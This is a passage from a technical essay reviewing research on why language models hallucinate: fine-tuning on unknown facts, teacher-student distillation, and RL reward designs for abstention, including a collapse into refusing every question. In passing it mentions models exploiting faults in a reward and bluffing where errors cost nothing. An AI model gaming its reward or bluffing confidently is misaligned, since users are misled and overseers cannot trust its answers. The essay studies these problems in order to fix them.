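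A model that ignores the name in a question will name a plausible university for anyone. This is close to the habit of ungrounded answering that Gekhman and colleagues proposed. But the damage spread more to questions with similar wording than to those with similar meaning, which suggests a narrower habit than a general tendency to guess.

### What the interference results refute

Kaplan's results count most against treating the drop in accuracy on known facts as evidence for Schulman's argument. The team defined a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman's argument is about questions the model could never answer, and on its own it gives no reason to expect a loss of known facts. None of the training sets in these experiments included abstentions, so the results do not show whether unknown facts make a model less likely to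 abstain.

These results weaken the claim that copying unknown answers teaches a model to ignore its stored knowledge in general. The model copied a million answers that it could not have known, all with random identifiers, and still recalled most of what it knew about real places. However, it might have learned to answer without using its knowledge only when the subject looked like an identifier. If that habit spread to similar-looking questions, it would produce the same gradual pattern in the table as interference. Self-distillation can't distinguish between these explanations, because a penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier predictions would limit a new habit as well as protect old facts.

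Interference might even explain some guesses about things a model never knew. Before fine-tuning, Shen and colleagues could separate known facts from invented ones in a plot of Llama's internal activations. After full fine-tuning on one set of invented facts, a different set that the model had never seen overlapped with the known ones. Storing facts about some unfamiliar subjects may make other unfamiliar subjects register as familiar. In that case, the model would still be set to answer only what it knows, but it would be worse at distinguishing that from what it doesn't know.

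False familiarity fits the lost abstentions in Shen's experiment, but it fits Kang's results less well. Kang's experiment compared a model that had learned correct answers with one that had learned to abstain. The two differed only in their training targets for unfamiliar questions, and the model that had learned to abstain still recognized such questions after fine-tuning. The choice between B and C is even harder to explain by false familiarity. The evidence therefore supports Claim 3 well as an account of what a model does when it lacks an answer, but poorly as an account of why it forgets.

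### An experiment to separate the two

A better test would teach a model the same facts in different ways and measure separately how many facts it forgets and how often it guesses. Researchers could begin, as Dang's team did, by training a model on biographies of invented people, so that they know exactly which facts it has learned. They would then train it to answer questions about those people and to abstain when asked about people it has never read about.

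The next round of training would use only questions paired with correct answers, in three versions of equal size. The first would cover people whose facts the model can already recall, to measure how much damage comes from training without abstentions. The second would cover new people. The third would use the same questions as the second, but only after the model had been trained on those people's biographies as ordinary text and could recall the facts. All the tests would use people left out of these questions, some whose facts the model could recall and some who appeared nowhere in its training.

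| Version | If copying unknown answers teaches guessing | If new facts interfere with old knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Known people | Comparison level | Comparison level |
| New people | More guesses about strangers | Lost facts about known people, and perhaps more guesses |
| New people, biographies first | About the same as for known people | The same damage, mostly before the questions begin |

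The third version separates the two explanations. The model has to store the same facts either way, so interference should do similar damage. But by the time it sees the questions, it knows the answers, so copying them would no longer teach it to answer without knowing. Researchers would need to test the model between the reading and the questions. Extra guesses at that point could come from interference, or from the wider kind of cloning that Gao saw in pretraining. Repeating the experiment with random identifiers instead of the new people's names would help tell these apart, because interference should then nearly disappear.

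The timing of the errors might also help show whether the model has learned to guess. In the experiments by Gekhman's and Kaplan's teams, forgetting grew as the model learned the new facts. A habit of guessing could appear sooner, while the model still gets most of the new answers wrong, because training starts penalizing abstention at the first step. Early errors would not prove such a habit, though, because Zucchet's models lost old facts before they had learned much about the new people. Forgetting and guessing might well occur together. Training on new people would then cause both, and reading the biographies first would remove only the extra guesses.

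## What happens when the demonstrator is a stronger model?

Many of the answers developers now train on come from another model instead of a person. Researchers call this distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student. Schulman's example was Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. As The Decoder reported, he predicted that a smaller network trained this way would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. Its answers would sound like the larger model's, but it would not have stored the same facts.

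Goldberg added that the student probably knows a different set of facts from the teacher, not just a smaller one. It may therefore also learn to abstain on questions that it could answer and the teacher could not. OpenAI had put a lot of work into training its models to abstain when they lacked an answer, but those abstentions fit what OpenAI's models know, so a student that copies them learns to abstain where those models lack an answer, whether or not it has one itself.

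A small student has usually learned fewer facts than its teacher, so it should give unfounded answers more often than it abstains unnecessarily. Unnecessary abstentions become more likely when the student's pretraining text is newer than the teacher's or covers a specialty that the teacher's did not.

### Confidence without the facts

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published a month after the lecture, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models (GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA) to imitate ChatGPT. They used about 87,000 examples of its output, mostly conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers then compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

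Tests of factual knowledge gave a different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

The conversations lowered the scores, as Schulman's prediction would suggest, but Gudibande and colleagues suspected that this was because conversational training clashed with the test's format, which expects an answer of a few words. The bottom row doesn't fit a simple reading of the prediction. Those models trained on 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT, presumably including some answers they didn't know, and they got more of the test questions right. They may have become better at recalling what they had stored, as the model in Gekhman's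 experiment did after training on facts it only partly knew. They may also have guessed more often, but we can't tell from a score that counts only right answers.

The evidence on tone is clearer. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of the original LLaMA's answers, 98% to 99% of the imitators' and 98% of ChatGPT's. When asked how one family of learning algorithms improves on another, ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. The best imitator's answer had the same structure but was entirely wrong. The crowd workers often missed such errors because finding them would have taken expertise or a lot of time.

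The imitators also picked up some of ChatGPT's tendency to avoid producing toxic text, so a student can copy refusals. But refusing on safety grounds doesn't depend on which facts the student has learned, so this experiment doesn't test Goldberg's worry about unneeded abstentions.

*Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) tested Schulman's prediction more directly and found that models fine-tuned on a larger model's output gave more wrong answers to unseen questions. This agrees with the prediction, but a count of wrong answers doesn't show whether the models were guessing or had forgotten what they knew.

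A teacher can also pass on confidence that its own knowledge doesn't justify. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterward. On questions of fact, it attributed many of the failures to overconfidence that the teacher had acquired in RL. The right answer often still appeared in 16 attempts, but it was no longer the most common answer. This is closer to the forgetting in the fine-tuning experiments than to guessing about facts the students never learned.

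### Scoring the student's own words

A teacher model can do something that a person can't do cheaply, which is to score every word of every answer the student writes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, describes the method:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher processes the same prompt and answer. It writes nothing, but at each position it computes the probability that it would have given the student's token.
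3. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with high scores more probable and tokens with low scores less probable.

Suppose the student writes that the railway station opened in 1888. If the student gave that year a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is about −5.7. If the student had written 1887, with a probability of 0.5 against the teacher's 0.98, the score would have been about +0.7. In RL, a single reward for the whole answer would indicate only that the answer was wrong, whereas these scores identify the year as the error.

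The method addresses a mismatch between training and use. A cloned student is trained on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. Thinking Machines gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores were low at the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but not at the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

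Many developers have adopted the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used more than ten specialized teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, and that Qwen3's developers say the method takes about a tenth as much compute as RL.

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyze theoretically when scoring the student's own text beats cloning. Earlier theory had shown that cloning is about as good as any method when the demonstrator is reliable and the student can represent its behavior. Sriraman's team considered a demonstrator that makes a random error with probability $\eta$ at each step. In a task of $H$ steps, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With a 10% error rate and 100 steps, only about one demonstration in 38,000 contains no error. If the student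 can instead query the demonstrator at each point along its own path, the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of $H$. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics, their version of on-policy distillation clearly beat cloning when the teacher was noisy and roughly matched it when the teacher was clean.

That advantage comes from filtering out a teacher's mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues treat a demonstrator who observes more than the learner as a separate problem, so their guarantees do not cover the teacher in Schulman's argument, whose correct answers depend on information the student lacks.

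### Could a teacher's scores lead a student to abstain?

In principle they could, because the scores penalize wrong answers heavily. Averaged over the student's own answers, the penalty is a quantity called the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and gives most weight to what the student tends to write. Suppose the student can't tell which year $h$ the teacher knows to be right. The behavior that minimizes the average penalty is then

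$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_h P(h \mid x)\,\log D(y \mid x, h)\Big),$$

where $D$ is now the teacher's probability for the whole answer $y$. This is a geometric average, where cloning leads to the ordinary average $\bar D$. An answer does badly if any likely version of the teacher would find it wildly improbable.

Suppose the student's beliefs are 0.5 for 1887, 0.3 for 1888 and 0.2 for 1891, and that a teacher who knows the year writes "I don't know" 1% of the time and names each wrong year in one of every 10,000 answers. A clone would abstain 1% of the time. A student that followed the formula would abstain about 45% of the time, because the formula penalizes a wrong year much more than an abstention. If the teacher were less certain and named each wrong year in one of every 100 answers, the student would abstain only about 6% of the time.

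Thinking Machines' implementation of the method loses most of this benefit because it scores each token in isolation, ignoring its effect on later tokens. Whichever year is right, the teacher nearly always opens with a plain statement, so the student learns to do the same. The student is penalized for a wrong year only when it writes the year, after its opening has already committed it to naming one. The company found that looking further ahead did not improve performance, but it reported results for mathematics, instruction following and recall of company documents, not for abstention.

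### Facts that do not pass to the student

On-policy distillation could still close the knowledge gap if the student learned the missing facts from the teacher's scores. Tang and Yang (2026) tested this with invented facts in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so nobody could work out an entry from the others. The student learned 20 tables. The teacher was a copy of the student that had learned five more, so the two differed only in what they knew.

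The student then answered questions about the five new tables while the teacher scored its tokens. Afterwards, students across four models correctly answered an average of 13% of direct questions about those tables. Students learned skills far more easily. When the teacher had instead learned a new way of combining the tables that both models knew, students solved 79% of problems with unfamiliar structures, compared with under 1% when the teacher had nothing extra to teach.

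Tang and Yang trace the difference to the reverse KL. If the student gives the right entry almost no probability, that entry has almost no weight in the penalty, so training pushes the student away from its wrong answers without pulling it towards the right one. The forward KL uses the teacher's probabilities as weights, so it penalizes the student heavily for giving little probability to an answer that the teacher favors. Switching to the forward KL, with the students still writing their own text, raised accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. The students learned about the same number of facts whether the training text came from the teacher or the student.

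The result was similar with real facts. The researchers trained a teacher on 809 questions about recent information, mostly too new for the student to know, and the teacher scored 85% on them. After distillation on the same questions, the student scored 10%, slightly below its initial 11%. Distillation from a different teacher, trained on competition mathematics, raised the student's score on new problems from 17% to 24%.

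Other work also suggests that on-policy distillation transfers something other than answers. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that a good teacher remained effective even when the training set held only problems the teacher got wrong. A larger gap in ability between teacher and student does not necessarily help, either. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest of several teachers was the least useful to a small student, apparently because its reasoning was too different from the student's.

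The knowledge gap therefore mostly remains after on-policy distillation with the reverse KL. When Tang and Yang gave a distilled student a seven-step problem on the new tables, it used the correct layout throughout but filled in wrong numbers. This resembles what Schulman predicted, but it doesn't show that distillation taught the student to guess, because the student had learned the layout earlier and had no way to abstain.

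Developers can also distill earlier, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning called mid-training. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) compared this with ordinary next-token training. For the facts about which the teacher was most uncertain, distillation pushed the student towards the right token only about half as strongly as next-token training did. By mid-training, these make up most of the facts that a student hasn't yet learned, so distillation left it with poorer recall. Matching the teacher's probabilities exposes the student to the teacher's uncertainty, which a single written answer would hide. But that uncertainty depends on what the teacher has learned, so the teacher may assign high probability to a fact that the student was never trained on.

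### Teachers that have seen the answer

Even if a student learns few of its teacher's facts, it may pick up the teacher's manner. The clearest evidence comes from self-distillation with a teacher that sees the solution. Kim and colleagues had found that copying such a teacher's finished answers made a student worse at mathematics, and they also tried on-policy self-distillation. When the teacher's prompt contained a full solution, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% relative to its original value, and the student used fewer words that express doubt. Ordinary RL on the same training problems raised the score slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%.

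To test whether the missing doubt caused the damage, Kim's team ran RL with a penalty on the ten words they had counted as signs of doubt. Answers became shorter and scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. The harm from self-distillation grew when they let the teacher change along with the student. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which then trained the student to be even more confident.

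Expressing doubt did not always help. In chemistry, where the training and test questions came from the same six types, self-distillation shortened the answers and improved accuracy. Kim's team concluded that expressing doubt matters most when problems are varied and unfamiliar. Robert and Qader describe results in which giving the teacher extra information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17%. They consider partial hints, such as feedback on an error, less harmful than a full solution because they leave several lines of reasoning open.

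The problem is probably common in this kind of training, because the teacher's extra information matters most when the student has made a mistake. When Hossain and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in the usual way, about 72% of its attempts never reached a correct answer.

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured confidence directly by having models end each answer with an estimate of how likely it was to be right. They trained two models by on-policy self-distillation, with expert demonstrations in the teacher's prompt. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 90% to 97%, while its accuracy rose from 31% to 49%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore narrowed from 59 points to 48, although the researchers describe the result as worsening overconfidence. The gap also narrowed in their other three comparisons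 with this method, because accuracy improved more than confidence did.

The better evidence is that a model's stated confidence can stop distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On tasks that involved using software tools, Qwen3-8B's average confidence reached 99.6%. The chance that a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, mainly because so many answers had the same number. But this measure improved on those tasks for the other model, Olmo 3 7B.

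Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by basing the confidence figure on the student's own success rate. The student first attempted each question several times (eight was enough), and the share it got right replaced the confidence figure in the training text. The teacher still guided the reasoning, so the student was still imitating a target prepared for it, but the confidence in that target now reflected the student's own ability. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-8B's average confidence fell to 70%, within a point of its accuracy, and that accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary self-distillation.

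## Why might reinforcement learning teach a model when to answer?

Zhang's team reduced a student's overconfidence by replacing the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate. RL uses the same information more directly because it scores the model's own answers. According to Claim 5, such scores can teach a model to answer when it knows and to abstain when it doesn't. This is easy to prove for an ideal learner but harder to show for a network that improves in small steps.

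### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-L$, where the developer chooses the penalty $L$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L = (1+L)p - L.$$

This is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$, so the best policy answers above that threshold and abstains below it.

In the railway station example, the model gives its top answer, 1887, a probability of 50%. If $L = 0$, naming the year scores half a point on average, so the model should guess. If $L = 1$, naming the year scores 0 on average, the same as abstaining. If $L = 3$, it loses a point on average, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a developer can get the same thresholds by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining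 scores 0.75, the model should answer only above 75%, as with a penalty of 3.

The scores also affect which year the model names. Reinforcement learning favors always giving the most probable year, which is right more often than a year sampled from the model's probabilities, the way a model trained only to imitate would pick one.

No single penalty suits every question, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. *TIAR* (2026) objects instead that the common choice of $L = 1$ fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the question is. Its alternative gives up to 1 point for abstaining when all of the model's attempts fail, and takes away up to 1 point when they all succeed. But at $p = 0.5$ answering and abstaining are still both worth zero, so the threshold doesn't move. The change only strengthens the incentive to answer above the threshold and to abstain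 below it. A fixed threshold isn't really a flaw, either, because $p$ is already lower for harder questions.

### What the model's mistakes reveal

The trainer needs to know the right answer but doesn't need to know $p$. Suppose two models each attempt the station question eight times, with a penalty of 3. One was trained on text about the station and writes 1887 every time, for an average score of 1. The other guesses and gets three right and five wrong, for an average of −1.5. If the second model also writes "I don't know" once, that reply scores 0, which is above the model's average, so training makes it more likely. The first model learns to answer and the second learns to abstain from the same question and answer key, whereas cloning would give both the same target.

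Goldberg argued informally that made-up answers score badly in the long run, but this depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, a model loses nothing by making something up. Goldberg suggested a suitable reward, with very high scores for right answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors, but warned that it would be hard to get right.

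An answer key covers only the training questions, so the model has to learn a rule that carries over to others. That rule can depend only on some internal signal $s$ of whether the model knows the answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of training theoretically, writing $\bar q(s)$ for the model's average accuracy on questions that produce the signal $s$. The best policy answers when $\bar q(s)$ is above $L/(1+L)$. Claim 5 depends on claim 4 here, because if a false association produces the same signal as a real memory, and most answers with that signal are right, the best policy is to state the falsehood too.

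### Grading that never favors abstaining

Many developers use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best reply under this grading, whatever the model believes. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for errors.

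"Why Language Models Hallucinate" mainly criticizes benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Benchmark scores are not training rewards, so they affect a model's behavior only indirectly. But developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores. On the nine benchmarks, a method that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions gains nothing, and it scores lower if it also withholds a few right answers.

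*KARL* (Cheng Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, using right-or-wrong grading as the reward. Abstentions fell from 6% of replies to none. Wrong answers also fell, from 55% to 44%, because right answers rose from 39% to 56%. RL of this kind can reduce errors by improving recall, but it also trains away abstention, which a model needs when recall fails.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A single model could then guess when told that errors carry no penalty and abstain when told that each error loses 9 points. They tested this on four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

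When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the second answer served only to help the model choose the better of the two.)

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than refusing every question. They were given the scoring rule but didn't follow the best policy, either because they misestimated their chances of being right or because they didn't use those estimates to decide when to answer.

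### What human preferences leave out

In RLHF, nobody sets $L$, the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai's team notes that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, from one small enough to make guessing worthwhile at 1% confidence to one large enough to make abstaining better even at 99%.

A reward model turns rankings into scores, and the gaps between the scores depend on how consistently people prefer one reply to another. Suppose contractors prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 3, and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 73% of the time, a gap of about 1. This is equivalent to giving a right answer 1 point, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer a penalty of one-third, so the model should answer whenever it is more than 25% sure. If the contractors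 were equally consistent about both comparisons, the penalty would be 1. Neither penalty reflects how much harm the wrong answer does, which is one way to understand Schulman's complaint, reported by The Decoder, that the reward model gives no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another.

Contractors also miss errors. Suppose they catch a share $c$ of wrong answers and score the rest as if they were right. The expected score for answering becomes

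$$1 - (1-p)\,c\,(1+L).$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75% if contractors catch every error and 50% if they catch half. If they catch a quarter, the expected score is $p$, as under right-or-wrong grading, and the model should always guess. The share they catch will probably also fall during training, because training rewards wrong answers that sound right. A reward model trained on these judgments would miss the same kinds of errors, so collecting more comparisons from the same people would not help much.

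Long answers are a problem even with perfect checking. Kalai's team counts an answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. A biography with 30 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, is entirely correct only 21% of the time. With a penalty of 1 for an error, the best policy is to refuse to write it, even though a biography without the few doubtful claims would serve the reader better. A reward for long answers therefore has to score claims separately, and someone has to decide how much to penalize a missing claim.

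### Replies the model never tries

RL can strengthen a reply only if the model produces it. Suppose a model writes "I don't know" once in 100,000 replies, and training samples eight replies to each of 1,000 questions. There is about a 92% chance that none of the 8,000 replies will be "I don't know", and in that case even a large reward for that answer has no effect.

Goldberg therefore proposed cloning some abstentions first and then using RL. The cloned examples only have to make "I don't know" common enough for the model to try it on many questions. They don't have to closely match what the model knows, because the scores can then make abstaining more likely on some questions and less likely on others.

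An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that the problem can persist through later training. They trained Llama in two stages, the second of which rewarded abstaining on any question that the model got wrong in every attempt. When the first stage used only right-or-wrong rewards, the model had stopped abstaining by the start of the second, so there were no abstentions to reward. The final model never abstained, and 44.5% of its answers were wrong. When half of the first-stage questions also carried the reward for abstaining, the final model abstained on 40.6% of questions. A developer could easily cause the same problem by running ordinary RL on right-or-wrong tasks before teaching abstention.

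### How much the KL penalty resists

Leo Gao worried that the KL penalty resists a repair to calibration as much as any other change. A formula in Che's paper makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect. Describe the model's tendency to answer a question by its log-odds $v$, where $v = 0$ means that it answers half the time and $v = 5$ that it answers 99.3% of the time. Let $v_0$ be the value before RL and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. If training could adjust each question separately, it would settle at

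$$v = v_0 + \frac{(1+L)p - L}{\beta}.$$

With a penalty of 3, answering the station question loses a point on average. If the model starts at $v_0 = 5$, training with a heavy KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, settles at $v = 3$, and the model still answers 95% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, training settles at $v = -15$, and the model almost never answers.

Che's team gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for $\beta$ in RLHF. Even at the top of that range, the point where this model answers half the time moves only from 75% to about 69%. So the resistance is fairly small, at least when the reward is measured in points like these. It grows if the developer raises $\beta$ to stop the model from exploiting faults in the reward, which is the situation Leo Gao had in mind. But the formula doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the same weights handle every question, so an adjustment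 for one question affects the others.

### How a penalty for errors can lead to refusing everything

Because questions share weights, training can go wrong in the opposite direction. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, penalizing errors drives a model towards refusing every question, including those it can answer. Write $\sigma(v)$ for the probability that the model answers. The push that training gives to $v$ on each question is

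$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\Big[(1+L)p - L - \beta\,(v - v_0)\Big].$$

The square brackets contain the expected score for answering and the pull of the KL penalty back towards the original model. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore gets almost no push to start again from either the reward or the KL penalty.

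If each question had its own setting, this would do no lasting harm, because training would still move each setting in the right direction, if slowly. It does harm when learning to answer fewer hard questions also makes the model answer fewer easy ones. Suppose 80 of every 100 training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20 are easy, with a 95% chance. With a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82%. Answering everything loses 250 points on the hard questions and gains 14.5 on the easy ones, so the quickest improvement is to answer all questions less often. By the time the model has stopped losing points on the hard questions, it rarely attempts the easy ones, and training does little to make it answer them again.

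Meanwhile, the average score rises from about −2.4 towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady progress. Che's team shows that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time.

The KL penalty doesn't rule out refusing everything, because the penalty for doing so is finite. For a model that originally answers 99% of questions, the KL term for total refusal is about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.23 points per question, much less than the 2.4 points lost by answering everything. The usual penalty gives most weight to replies that the trained model still produces. A penalty weighted by the original model's probabilities would grow without limit as answers disappeared, which would keep the model answering at least occasionally.

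The collapse depends on three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the class of models the proof covers:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share a confidence signal with a limited range, so the model cannot easily separate easy questions from hard ones.
- The model chooses during training whether to answer or abstain.

Hard factual questions can easily meet the first condition. Che's team cites a benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. A developer can avoid the condition by including more questions that the model can answer or by starting with a smaller penalty.

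A common way of computing how strongly to reinforce each reply can also change the effective penalty for wrong answers. Many developers sample a group of replies to each question, subtract the group's average score from each reply's score, and divide by the spread of the scores. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain and one gives a wrong answer. The wrong answer then scores about −2.6 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, because a larger penalty also widens the spread. A lone right answer scores about +2.6. So once a model rarely answers, the effective penalty is 1. If the intended penalty was 4.5, the model learns to answer questions on which it is only 50% to 82% sure, although that penalty should have discouraged such guesses.

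### The tests on language models

Che's team tested the theory on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, using short trivia questions and a penalty of 4.5. To meet the first condition, they chose a mixture of training questions. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. Each reply had to begin with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could directly read the model's probability of answering.

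The researchers then tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to reply, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly. This happened in all three runs.

A paired set of runs shows that the hard questions caused the collapse. When the team removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1. At the end of the collapsed runs, the push from the reward was exactly zero on a fixed set of questions, and the push from the KL penalty was less than a billionth. In the paired run, the push from the reward was 108 on the same scale.

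A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, and the model refused nearly everything for about 6,000 steps before recovering. By the end, its median probability of answering the easy questions was back at 1, though the average was only 0.65. The theory predicts this kind of recovery, but only after a delay that can exceed any reasonable training budget.

These experiments used one family of models, a mixture built to meet the first condition, and a forced choice at the first token. Che's team did not test models that can phrase a refusal however they like. Results from Gao and colleagues suggest that the problem also occurs outside this artificial setup. When they used a penalty of 1 and allowed ordinary replies such as "I don't know", training with their smallest batches led Llama to abstain on every question. They call this the "abstention trap" and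 explain it in a similar way. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If abstaining scores higher than an error, those groups train the model to abstain more. Once every reply in every group is an abstention, all the scores are equal and learning stops.

Larger batches avoided total refusal, though accuracy still dropped early on. Other teams have also trained models with three-way rewards without a collapse. Che's team suggests that the other teams' training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than refusing. It also notes that those teams used a penalty of 1, which the adjustment for spread leaves unchanged.

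### Training a confidence report instead

The repair that Che's team proposes is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its score is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. After training, the system shows the answer only if $c$ is above $L/(1+L)$.

Because of the squared term, the model minimises its average loss by reporting its actual chance of being right. If it is right half the time and always reports 90%, it loses 0.41 on average, but if it reports 50%, it loses only 0.25. Training pushes the report towards the actual chance in proportion to the gap between them, so the push doesn't fade as the report nears zero. The model also attempts every question, so it keeps learning which ones it can answer.

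Without the first term, the squared term would reward a model for being reliably wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence would score 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by always giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Any weight $\alpha$ above 1 removes this incentive. With $\alpha = 2$, the value used in the tests, the calibrated model scores 1.39 and the always-wrong model still scores 1.

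On the same mixture of questions, this method didn't collapse. For the small model, the share of answers that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But the average squared error of its confidence fell only from 0.27 to 0.22. A model that was right 69% of the time and always reported 69% would have an error of about 0.21, so the small model's reported confidence probably did little to separate right answers from wrong ones overall. The larger model, again in a single run, finished with 98% of answers passing the threshold, 94% accuracy and an error of 0.05.

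Schulman wanted RL to teach the model when to write "I'm not sure". With this repair, the model instead learns to estimate its chance of being right, and a fixed rule outside the model decides whether to show the answer. The developer can therefore choose the penalty after training and set a stricter one for medical questions than for trivia. But in the language-model tests, the researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal activations. They haven't shown that the method works when the model has to state its confidence in words.

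## Has reinforcement learning reduced hallucination in practice?

RL has reduced hallucination in experiments where the reward penalized false statements, but it has often made models guess more when the reward measured something else, such as general quality or success at mathematics. Schulman co-wrote the paper that provided the earliest evidence against his proposal.

### What the InstructGPT results measured

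In a 2023 guide to RLHF, the machine learning writer Chip Huyen raised the same objection as one of Goldberg's readers: in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the RLHF model hallucinated more than the model trained by SFT alone. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT to the public, and OpenAI included these figures, which combine several model sizes:

| | GPT-3 | SFT only | SFT and RLHF |
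|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Ouyang and colleagues report a 21% hallucination rate for the RLHF model in their paper. A different figure is reported elsewhere, but both are at least twice the SFT model's rate.

The top row covers only tasks with a supplied text, such as summarization, where supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the hallucination rate from 41% to 8%. This doesn't count against Schulman's argument, which gives no reason to expect imitation to increase hallucination on such tasks.

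RLHF still undid some of the reduction in hallucination that imitation had produced. One likely reason is that Ouyang's team told the contractors labeling the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and reversed that order only for the final evaluation. A reward model trained on their rankings could well favor an answer with extra, unsupported detail.

The bottom row is closer to the question. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, which the model must answer without a document. SFT did not improve the score, while RLHF doubled it. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, the RLHF models tended to do so instead of stating a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

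However, a popular misconception is different from an unknown fact, because the training data probably included both the myth and its correction, and the model has to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, which suggests that RLHF taught it to hedge without fully teaching it when to do so.

### Calibration before and after post-training

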